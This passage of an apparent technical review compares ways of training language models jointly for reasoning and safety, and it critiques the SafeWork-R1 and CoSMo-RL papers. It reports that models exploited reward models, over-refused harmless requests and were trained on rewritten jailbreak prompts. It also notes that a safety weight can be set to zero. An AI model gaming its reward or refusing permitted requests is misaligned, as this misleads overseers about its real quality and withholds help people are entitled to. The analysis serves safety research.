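With MCPO, the joint model beat the single-domain models in every domain except tool use. Its average over ten benchmarks was 3.2 points higher than that of the best competing method for joint training. The margin was 1.7 points when MCPO was built on GRPO instead of DAPO, so some of the lead comes from DAPO. MCPO also requires extra gradient calculations, which need more compute as responses get longer.

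Joint training can also spread a habit to prompts where it is unwanted. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection describes training one model on helpfulness, safety, instruction-following and some tool use. Certain tool-use tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model started asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection fixed this by adding two graders to the helpfulness reward, one that penalised unnecessary content and one that penalised withheld content, including unwarranted refusals.

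The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers trained specialist models because good performance across domains was hard to reach with joint reinforcement learning.

### One objective after another

In a staged design, each run starts from the model that the previous run produced. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade (December 2025) this way, one domain at a time, and COSMO-RL uses two stages. Each stage needs only its own rewards and can have its own settings. But changing an early stage means repeating all the later ones, and a later stage may undo what an earlier one achieved.

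In an idealised case, the order makes no difference. As in Cho and colleagues' derivation, suppose training can adjust the probability of every response separately and finds the best policy under a reward and a reference penalty. The first stage starts from $p_0$ and trains on $r_1$. The second trains on $r_2$, with the first stage's result as its reference:

$$p_1\propto p_0\,e^{r_1/\beta},\qquad p_2\propto p_1\,e^{r_2/\beta}=p_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

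Running the stages in either order gives the same policy as a joint run on the sum of the rewards. But the result depends on the reference model. Suppose the starting model is correct half the time and, independently, safe half the time. Each reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Training | Correct | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 88% | 50% |
| Accuracy, then safety with the accuracy-trained model as reference | 88% | 88% |
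| Accuracy, then safety with the original model as reference | 50% | 88% |
| Both in one run | 88% | 88% |

If the original model is still the reference in the second stage, the best policy for that stage retains nothing learned in the first, because the objective no longer rewards accuracy and the penalty pulls the model back to the original. Resetting the reference between stages avoids this particular problem.

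In real training, all prompts share the same weights, and a safety stage can make safe partial help too rare for a later helpfulness stage to reinforce. How much a stage erases of what earlier stages taught also depends on the kind of training, and the largest safety taxes came from late stages of supervised training.

Some developers reject stages for these reasons. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns of a "see-saw effect" in which improving one domain degrades another, and attributes it to both sequential supervised training and weight averaging. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the final policy would depend on the order of the domains. These concerns explain a design choice, but they are not measurements of how large the effect is.

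Order can also limit how long a model trains on a reward it could learn to exploit. DeepSeek reportedly used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. In the first version of Reflection's training, scores on held-out conversations peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the helpfulness reward model.

Reflection solved this by switching to stronger judges and harder comparison responses, fixing the exploits it found, and collecting new human ratings every two weeks on responses from the latest models. It didn't rely on shorter training, and in the final version scores rose throughout the run. A short last stage may therefore be a sensible precaution when the reward model is weak, but a better reward model can make it unnecessary.

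### Averaging weights and mixing policies

Training separate models keeps the objectives from competing until someone combines the models. The simplest way to combine them is to average their weights. This approach goes back to a 2023 paper called "Rewarded soups", which starts from models trained on different rewards and forms

$$\theta=\lambda_1\theta_1+\dots+\lambda_K\theta_K,\qquad \lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_K=1$$

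A developer can try a different trade-off by changing the coefficients, without further training. The models need the same architecture, and in practice they should be trained from the same starting model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that specialists with a common base also share a vocabulary, so a developer can use the same set of models for either averaging or distillation.

Averaging works only if a partial change in the weights produces a useful change in behaviour. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of a model and six specialists trained from it, which shrinks each specialist's changes to one seventh. The average still recovered 74% of the specialist's improvement in business understanding, but it scored below the original model on general reasoning and agentic business tasks. Moving the weights gradually from the original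 model's toward the reasoning specialist's brought little improvement until the two nearly matched.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combine the models' predictions instead. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. At each token, it adds the scores (logits) from the positive policies and subtracts those from the negative one:

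$$z=\alpha_1z_1+\dots+\alpha_Kz_K-\gamma z^-,\qquad \alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_K-\gamma=1$$

Suppose a response can begin by complying or refusing. The odds of complying are 4 to 1 under the helpfulness policy, 1 to 9 under the safety policy and 3 to 1 under the negative policy. With $\gamma=0.05$ and weights of 0.525 each on helpfulness and safety, the mixture complies 38% of the time. Raising the safety weight to 0.8 and lowering the helpfulness weight to 0.25 reduces this to 19%. Developers can adjust these weights after training, but anyone with the model's parameters could set the safety weight to zero.

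In theory, any policy that can be reached by mixing policies can also be reached by mixing rewards. Liang, Zhong and colleagues derive the mixture as the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, minus penalties for failures and KL divergence. Any advantage of mixing policies must therefore come from easier optimisation or from being able to choose the weights later. The policies also aren't fully separate, because to save memory they share one network, with a different learned prefix for each reward. All the positive policies update the shared weights, so their gradients can still conflict.

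The gains were largest on format. On GPQA, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model followed the required format in 81% of responses after PRISM, compared with at most 28% after GRPO or GDPO, but its accuracy was only 2 points higher than the best of them. The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on helpfulness and safety. These are the results on three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Usefulness, GRPO | Usefulness, PRISM | Harmlessness, GRPO | Harmlessness, PRISM |
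|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03 | 3.17 | 3.49 | 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 6.36 |

PRISM did better on both qualities, but only slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF. The scores appear to come from the reward models that guided the training, so the gains could reflect reward hacking. With two rewards, the model has to run three branches for every token, which roughly triples the computation. Because the branches run in parallel, the time per response rose only from 2.01 to 2.04 seconds.

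### Distilling several specialists into one model

Many of the developers publishing technical reports in 2026 combine specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a specialist for each domain, usually by supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, starting from a common model.
2. Give the student a prompt and let it write its own response.
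3. Choose a specialist according to the prompt's domain, and have it compute its probabilities for the next token at every position in that response.
4. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

At each position, the student minimises the reverse KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

If the student begins a reply to a harmful request with a refusal 60% of the time and the teacher does so 95% of the time, the divergence at that position is 0.56. Each token gets its own correction, unlike in GRPO.

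The student writes the responses for the same reason that on-policy data reduced forgetting. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a student trained only to imitate its teachers' text never learns what to do after making its own mistakes. The student usually gets no other reward at this stage. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, sent each prompt to one of seven specialists and switched off the answer checks. A student trained this way can't exploit a reward model directly, but it can copy a specialist that has learned to exploit one.

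Running all the teachers takes a lot of memory. Solar Open 2 has twelve specialist teachers with 250 billion parameters each, which don't fit on the accelerators together, so its developers keep one loaded and swap the others in from ordinary memory. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token also increases the data that has to move between machines. Motif 3 avoids this by using only the teacher's probability for the token that the student generated. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses the full distributions because single-token estimates are noisy and can make training unstable.

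Liang, Qu and colleagues compared several ways of combining the same six specialists, using the same prompt pool and training budget for each. They measured how much of the specialists' average improvement the combined model recovered.

| Method | Average score | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 0% |
| Weight averaging | 71.0 | 24% |
| TIES, which averages only the largest weight changes | 71.6 | 42% |
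| Imitating the specialists' correct responses | 70.5 | 11% |
| Distillation on the specialists' responses | 71.0 | 24% |
| Distillation on the student's responses | 71.2 | 30% |
| IM-MOPD, an earlier method that starts from averaged weights | 73.0 | 80% |
| Their full method | 73.6 | 97% |
| Specialists, each on its own domain | 73.7 | 100% |

Ordinary on-policy distillation did worse than the best form of weight averaging. These differences look larger as percentages than they are, because the whole improvement is only 3.6 points. In a second test on public models and data, the full method recovered 97.5% and IM-MOPD 94.1%, so the full method's large lead in the first test may be specific to that set of specialists.

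They ablated three components that the ordinary version lacked. Starting from the original model instead of the averaged weights reduced recovery by 20 percentage points. Using random prompts, instead of ones that a specialist could solve and the original model couldn't, reduced it by 14 points. The largest drop, 31 points, came from removing an extra teacher, a frozen copy of the student's starting point that works much like a reference penalty.

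Averaging the loss over all tokens, without first averaging within each response and domain, also lowered performance by 31 points. This method gives longer responses more weight. Agentic responses averaged 5,400 tokens and perception responses 1,100, so an agentic response had about five times the weight of a perception response. None of the six specialists was trained for safety, but the problem could be worse in safety training because refusals are often short. A 200-token refusal would have one twenty-seventh of the weight of an average agentic response.

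The main distillation run took 550 GPU-hours. A second run of 35 GPU-hours then raised general reasoning from 96.9% to 99.6% of the specialist's score, while two other abilities fell by about a point. These GPU-hours don't include training the specialists.

### Refusals before and after distillation

Reflection's Beam is one of the few documented examples of how safety changes in this design. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Reflection trained an agentic expert for mathematics, programming and tool use, and an alignment expert for conversation and safety, then distilled both into one model. The agentic expert supervised all the mathematics and programming prompts, the alignment expert supervised all the safety prompts, and the two shared the instruction-following prompts equally.

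Safety prompts made up 5% of the alignment expert's reinforcement learning, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. During this stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, refusals fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless requests rose by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final results imply roughly the following:

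| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment expert, supervised training only | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment expert after reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Combined model | 89% | 82% |

Distillation removed most of the over-refusal but kept less than half of the gain in refusals of harmful requests. Reflection saw the same pattern in earlier versions of the model. Many users would prefer the combined model to the expert, but it doesn't closely reproduce the expert's behavior. The expert supervised every safety prompt, so either the student didn't finish learning from it or training on other prompts changed the student's refusals. Beam's distillation loss also averages over all tokens, which gives short refusals little weight, but nobody has tested whether this contributed.

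The size of the alignment expert also mattered. In an earlier comparison, Reflection increased it from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and method. Over-refusal fell by 49% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3%.

The combined model scored 96.9% on AIME 2026, nearly matching the agentic expert's 97.3%. It scored lower than the agentic expert on DeepSWE, a programming test (40.2 against 43.4), but higher on the other five agentic programming tests. It also kept the alignment expert's tendency to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, which rewarding only correct answers tends to remove. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual answers and abstention, the agentic expert scored 0.2, the alignment expert 10.7 and the combined model 11.3.

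A combined model might behave like one expert or the other depending on what a prompt looks like, which Reflection calls "split-braining". Reflection tested this by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations, and found no significant loss of reasoning. But the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues to show the alignment expert's behaviour. The main safety concern is a harmful request that looks like a programming task. Reflection's safety training included dangerous tool calls and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), which should help the model handle such requests.

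### Why teams disagree about order

Some of the disagreement comes from what teams compare their models with. In the experiment by Yu, Luo and colleagues, the joint run raised Qwen3-8B's average from 42.5% to 52.7%, but the single-domain models averaged 55.5%. The run looks successful compared with the original model but not compared with the single-domain models. A team that has no single-domain models may never notice the 2.8-point gap.

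Teams also use the word "stage" differently. It can mean either a short run of reinforcement learning or supervised training on another model's text. DeepSeek's worry about forgetting and NVIDIA's decision to train one domain at a time could both be reasonable given each team's data and settings.

How specialists were trained also affects how easily they combine. Liang, Qu and colleagues point out that most earlier studies created specialists by reinforcement learning alone, which kept them close to the starting model. Averaging the specialists' weights or training a model to imitate them then recovered most of the improvement. Both methods did poorly on the team's own specialists, which had also gone through large-scale supervised training.

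Developers also have practical reasons to prefer specialists. Separate teams can work on them in parallel, and a team can retrain one specialist without repeating the others' work, although it has to distil the combined model again. So the popularity of distillation in 2026 is not in itself evidence that it makes models safer.

The controlled comparisons cover only parts of the question. Yu, Luo and colleagues include safety and compare joint with single-domain training, but they don't vary the order of stages or combine the single-domain models. Liang, Qu and colleagues compare ways of combining specialist models, but they don't include one for safety. Reflection tracks safety through each step of one design but has no joint or staged version of Beam for comparison. A direct test would train the same starting model with the same data and budget under all three designs, run the stages in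 both orders, and measure reasoning, harmful responses and over-refusal each time.

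## Judging a finished run: SafeWork-R1 and CoSMo-RL

Few teams have the resources to train one model under all three designs, so most claims that reasoning and safety can improve together are based on a single model's scores before and after training. Shanghai AI Laboratory makes this claim for two closely related systems. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes one, and Ding and colleagues describe the other, CoSMo-RL, whose main model is CoSMo-R1. Both models start from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which reads images and text, and are trained with several rewards, learned verifiers, a staged schedule and the CPGD algorithm.

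### Six checks for a joint run

The first check is to compare the joint run with single-objective runs at equal compute, which can mean the same total compute or the same compute spent on the objective being tested. Suppose a joint run of 1,000 steps spends half its prompts on mathematics and half on safety, and scores 60% on a mathematics test. A mathematics-only run of 1,000 steps might score 65%, and one of 500 steps, with as many mathematics prompts as the joint run, might score 61%. Of the 5 points between the joint run and the longer mathematics-only run, 4 would then be due to training on fewer mathematics prompts and 1 to interference from the safety training.

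Developers should also plot the score for each objective on held-out prompts throughout the run, since the total reward can rise while training on one objective makes another worse. If safety peaked halfway through, an earlier checkpoint may be the better model, but developers can't tell that from a final score.

Repeating a training run with different random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance. If they vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be chance. Averaging three runs of each method reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. A larger benchmark doesn't reduce the variation between runs, because it only measures each model more precisely.

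Harmful and harmless prompts need separate scores, since their average can stay the same while a model refuses far more often. The tests should include abilities that no reward measures, such as following exact instructions. The judge should be independent of the reward models, because otherwise the evaluation can't reveal reward hacking. Human labels on a few hundred responses can expose a judge's mistakes, as they did for Han's judge.

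### The shared recipe

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions from stronger models. Some of these models can't process images, so the developers first turn the visual information into structured text. They then remove incorrect and repetitive solutions.

Reinforcement learning follows in two stages, first on general ability and then on safety, values and general ability together. Ding and colleagues chose this order because safety tends to fade when a model later trains on complex tasks. They also expected the easier safety objectives to overshadow reasoning if both started at once.

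The total reward for a response is a weighted sum:

$$R=w_1R_{\text{visual}}+w_2R_{\text{helpful}}+w_3R_{\text{format}}+w_4R_{\text{task}}$$

The task reward depends on the type of prompt, so only one of the last four rows below applies to a given response.

| Reward | What earns a high score | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Visual focus | Mentioning the key elements of the image | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Helpful | Useful, accurate answers that take account of risk | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
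| Format | Exactly one correctly marked reasoning passage | Pattern check |
| Task: safety | Safe responses | Safety verifier |
| Task: values | Respectful responses that fit human norms | Value verifier |
| Task: knowledge | Correct and confident answers | Knowledge verifier |
| Task: general | Complete, coherent and relevant answers | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |

Ding and colleagues keep the weights on comparable scales so that no reward dominates, although the rewards' variances matter too. The sum also has no gate, so a harmful response can make up some of its lost safety score through the other rewards. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a user asks something dangerous about a picture. A bare refusal might score 0 for visual focus, 0.5 for helpfulness, 1 for format and 1 for safety, a total of 2.5. A harmful answer that describes the picture in detail might score 1, 0, 1 and 0, a total of 2. Without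 the visual-focus reward, the refusal would lead by 1.5 instead of 0.5. A refusal that explains what is dangerous in the picture could score close to 4, so the sum favours the best response if the policy samples it.

### The three verifiers and the jailbreak data

The safety verifier is a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. According to *SafeWork-R1*, it sorts responses into six classes: safe refusals, safe answers with a warning, safe answers without risk, unsafe responses, unnecessary refusals and illogical text. Its training data includes 45,000 samples with images and text, and another 20,000 harmless requests with both answers and refusals. The verifier classified 94.0% of responses correctly on the public WildGuardTest but 85.7% on the laboratory's own test set.

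The value verifier is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that the laboratory trained with GRPO on 80,000 samples. It labels responses "good" or "bad", and its accuracy averaged 88.2% across public and internal tests. In its training data, a response to a malicious request counts as good only if it also guides the conversation towards something constructive. OpenAI's safe-completion training uses a similar standard for good refusals.

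The knowledge verifier is designed to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. Its developers sampled several answers to each question and treated disagreement between them as a sign of low confidence. They trained the verifier to prefer correct, confident answers over all others, including correct but uncertain ones. The largest version was tested on three benchmarks that check whether a verifier gives the better of two answers a higher score. It had the highest average of the models compared, but that average was only 68.1%.

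The training data also includes jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The developers rewrote unsafe questions with synonyms, different word orders and new sentence structures. For questions about images, GPT-4o picked out the relevant parts of the picture. Automatic rewriting takes less effort than searching for attacks that work on the current policy, but it can't adapt to the policy's weaknesses the way the repeated attacks in Safe RLHF did.

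### SafeWork-R1's two extra stages

SafeWork-R1 then goes through two more stages of reinforcement learning. The first encourages shorter reasoning, because the laboratory found that a model's reasoning is often less safe than its final answer. For each general prompt, the algorithm splits the sampled responses into a shorter and a longer half. It adds $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times the longer half's average reward to each shorter response's advantage, and subtracts $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times each longer response's own reward from that response's advantage.

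The laboratory set $\alpha$ to 0.05. If half of the longer responses are correct and receive a reward of 1, each shorter response gains 0.0125 and each correct longer one loses 0.025. Short wrong answers also receive the bonus, but it is tiny compared with the gap of about 1 between the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer. Safety and value prompts use ordinary GRPO. In one of its few ablations, the laboratory reports that a model trained with this objective scored higher on safety and values than one trained without it.

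In the second extra stage, the model learns to search for sources, read them and state how confident it is. A Lagrangian multiplier balances accuracy against reliability, a measure of how well confidence matches correctness. On four tests of factual knowledge, average accuracy rose from 26% for the original Qwen model to 43% for SafeWork-R1, while the share of wrong answers given with confidence fell from 43% to 8%. Reliability rose from 0.56 to 0.75, below the training constraint's target of 0.9.

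### Scores before and after training

The safety tests cover different kinds of failure. MM-SafetyBench contains harmful requests with images. MSSBench mixes safe and unsafe situations, and SIUO pairs images with questions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The reasoning average covers five tests, two of which appear in the table.

| Test (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CoSMo-R1 | SafeWork-R1 |
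|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 70.4 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | 53.8 | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | 38.2 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| XSTest, harmless questions | 91.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Safety average | 63.4 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Reasoning average | 61.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| IF-Eval | 86.3 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

The safety gains are large, and reasoning improved on all five tests, although OlympiadBench accounts for half of the average gain. But these gains are measured from before the supervised stage, which trained the model on solutions from stronger models. Imitation alone raised the scores of the s1.1 and OpenThinker models on hard mathematics problems, so it could explain much of the reasoning gain here. Scores from the end of the supervised stage would help separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning.

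The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a text-only model, are more informative. The model had already learned long reasoning by imitation, so the laboratory skipped the supervised stage and started with reinforcement learning.

| Test (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful responses | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful responses | 62.0 | 0.2 |
| XSTest, harmless questions answered | 96.8 | 98.0 |
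| AIME 2024 | 67.1 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9 | 50.5 |
| MATH500 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 58.1 |

This is the best evidence in either paper that reinforcement learning on mixed rewards can greatly improve safety without a general loss of reasoning. The model lost only seven questions on MATH500 and about two on GPQA. However, the evidence comes from a single run, and without a reasoning-only run for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the safety rewards reduced the gains in mathematics and programming.

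### The drop in instruction-following

IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. CoSMo-R1 scores 11.4 points below the original model, so its failure rate nearly doubled, from 13.7% to 25.1%. Both papers describe this as no significant drop. With roughly 540 prompts, sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 5 points, so the drop is almost certainly real for this model. Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that instruction-following held up or improved, but they concede in their discussion that it was in tension with safety.

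They blame safety training for the weaker instruction-following, but it may not be the cause. Tu and colleagues list the same problem among the drawbacks of training on verifiable rewards, and the supervised stage could also have contributed. Comparing a run trained only for reasoning with one trained only for safety would help identify the cause.

The general task reward is supposed to support instruction-following, but its grader scores completeness, coherence and relevance. A response can do well on all three and still exceed a word limit. A separate curve for IF-Eval would have shown when the score began to fall and whether the general task reward kept rising.

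*SafeWork-R1* comes closer to the second check by plotting safety against capability for successive checkpoints, and both rise together. But each checkpoint has only one overall capability score, which can rise while one ability declines. The laboratory's headline figure, an average improvement of 13.45% on seven general benchmarks, has the same weakness, because large gains on tests such as OlympiadBench outweigh the loss on IF-Eval.

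### Two papers with many of the same scores

CoSMo-R1 and SafeWork-R1 have the same scores, to one decimal place, on IF-Eval, all five reasoning tests and both tests of values, but their scores differ on three of the four safety tests, including by 11 points on SIUO. Two more stages of reinforcement learning could hardly change safety that much and leave every other score unchanged. Some of the scores therefore probably come from a different checkpoint than the one named in the table, and neither paper says which.

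The two papers also report matching results for the three other models the developers trained. Ding and colleagues present these results as evidence that CoSMo-RL works on models of different kinds and sizes. But according to *SafeWork-R1*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went through all four stages, and the DeepSeek model went through the extra stage on shorter reasoning. If so, these results don't test CoSMo-RL's shorter recipe on its own. The papers aren't independent replications of each other either, since Ding was one of SafeWork-R1's team leads.

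### What the ablations support

Ding and colleagues tested their design by removing rewards and changing the order of the training data. MSSBench is the most useful test here because it has separate scores for safe situations, where the model should help, and unsafe ones, where it shouldn't. FLAMES measures how often responses to adversarial Chinese prompts are completely harmless. Higher scores are better in every column.

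| Version | Safe situations (%) | Unsafe situations (%) | MSSBench average (%) | FLAMES (%) | Separation $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoSMo-R1 | 86.5 | 55.3 | 70.9 | 82.8 | 1.0 |
| Without visual focus | 89.2 | 38.5 | 63.8 | 62.8 | 0.8 |
| Without helpful | 94.2 | 44.0 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 1.3 |
| Without either | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 83.1 | 0.9 |
| Images, then text | 98.2 | 23.3 | 60.8 | 76.6 | 1.4 |
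| Text, then images | 96.0 | 32.0 | 64.0 | 83.9 | 1.2 |

The last column is not in the paper. It comes from the toy policy that refused harmful requests with probability $\sigma(b+2)$ and harmless ones with probability $\sigma(b-2)$. If $d$ replaces the 2, it measures how well the policy tells the two kinds of request apart, while $b$ is still its general tendency to refuse. With $s$ and $u$ as the scores on safe and unsafe situations, written as fractions,

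$$d=\tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+\ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]$$

Removing both the helpful and visual-focus rewards lowers the MSSBench average from 70.92 to 70.42. The reported percentages are consistent with about 600 safe and 600 unsafe prompts, which gives the average a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this drop is within sampling error. But without these rewards, the model does 17 points worse in safe situations and 16 points better in unsafe ones. These changes nearly cancel, so the average doesn't show the rewards' effect.

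The rewards also interact unexpectedly. Adding either one alone makes the model answer much more often, but with both it answers less often than with either alone. Sampling error is too small to explain this, but separate training runs might differ in how often they answer, and Ding and colleagues report only one result for each version.

They misread several rows of their results. They say that removing the visual-focus reward reduced unsafe responses and made the model reject more safe requests, but the scores show that unsafe responses increased and the model rejected fewer safe requests. They call the other benchmarks stable in that experiment, although the FLAMES score fell by 20 points. They say the MSSBench average improved slightly without the helpful reward, but it fell by 1.8 points. They also credit the helpful reward with reducing over-refusal, which holds only when the visual-focus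 reward is missing too. When only the helpful reward was removed, the model did better in safe situations than the full model.

The last two rows of the table compare joint training with training on images and text one after the other. Both sequential versions are more permissive than the full model, although Ding and colleagues conclude that one order makes the model too permissive and the other too restrictive. The version they call too restrictive scored 96% in safe situations. The experiment doesn't test whether to train reasoning before safety, because both versions change only the order of images and text.

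Ding and colleagues also say that joint training produces more nuanced decisions about what to refuse. The separation column doesn't support this, since both staged versions have a higher $d$ than the full model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 have $d$ values of about 1.8 and 2.2. CoSMo-R1 slightly beats their MSSBench averages because it is more cautious, but this caution lowers its score in safe situations to 86.5%, against 97.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99.2% for GPT-4.1. The estimates of $d$ depend on the assumed curve and, for scores near 100%, on a handful of errors, so small differences don't matter.

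The full model's scores raise further doubts. Its FLAMES score is 65.3% in the main results and 82.8% in the ablations, and its OlympiadBench scores are 59.9% and 64.3%. The OlympiadBench gap is larger than the effect of any ablation on that test. A different checkpoint or scoring procedure might explain these differences, but Ding and colleagues don't mention them.

They write in their introduction that the ablations confirm the need for policy stabilisation, staged optimisation and adversarial data, but none of them replaces CPGD with another algorithm, reverses the two main stages or removes the jailbreak data. The appendix contains details of the verifiers and rewards, results on other models and example conversations, but no test of the optimiser and no single-objective run. The claim that CPGD prevented policy drift in this system therefore rests on Liu and colleagues' experiments with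 mathematics.

### Judges related to the reward models

Qwen2.5-VL-72B grades helpfulness, visual focus and general quality, and it is also the model that CoSMo-RL trains. A grader with the same starting knowledge as the policy is likely to make the same mistakes. If the base model doesn't recognise a dangerous object in an image, the grader may reward a helpful answer about how to use the object. The value verifier also began as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so combining scores from several graders may provide fewer independent checks than it seems to.

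Some of the tests avoid this problem. FLAMES has its own scoring model, and GPT-4o judged the XSTest responses for SafeWork-R1. But GPT-4o counted only full refusals of harmless questions as failures, so the score of 99.2% could include partial refusals and doesn't rule out unnecessary caution. XSTest also covers only text. Ding and colleagues don't give the original Qwen model's separate scores on MSSBench, so it isn't clear whether training made refusals of harmless image prompts more common.

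SafeWork-R1's jailbreak tests rely on the same safety verifier that supplied rewards during training. The verifier classed 95.4% of SafeWork-R1's responses to single-message attacks as harmless, compared with 79.4% for the original Qwen model. For attacks spread over several messages, the figures were 90.2% and 60.6%. When the laboratory's researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful. They also noticed that SafeWork-R1 tends to add warnings, which the verifier's rewards may have encouraged.

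The single-message results are also puzzling, because the averages for GPT-4o and the original Qwen model are higher than their scores in both of the listed attack categories. The averages may include attacks outside those categories, but the laboratory doesn't list any.

A similar circularity affects its method for making responses safer without further training. At each step, the system generates four possible continuations, and separate value models score them for safety, values and knowledge. The system then weights the scores according to the prompt and keeps the best continuation. On 1,000 internal prompts, this raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. However, the safety verifier again produced that score, and the value models are trained to predict rewards for complete responses, so the method may partly select text that the verifier scores highly.

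The laboratory also recruited 243 people to talk with SafeWork-R1 and four other models, and kept 237 valid samples. Participants chose a topic from cases in SIUO and a benchmark on moral judgement, talked with each model for at least five turns and filled in a questionnaire. They rated SafeWork-R1 about as highly as the leading commercial models. These ratings are independent of the reward models, but they measure how trustworthy and useful users found each model. A user may trust a confident, polite answer that an expert would consider dangerous, so the ratings can't replace expert labels on a sample of the jailbreak responses.

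Outside researchers could run several of the missing tests. The public model card for *SafeWork-R1* lists an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can test the model with a different judge and score harmful and harmless image prompts separately. Single-objective baselines and repeated training runs would need the training data and a great deal of compute. Researchers could start with the smaller Qwen model, which needs less compute and whose MM-SafetyBench score rose from 50.1% to 88.3% under the laboratory's training.
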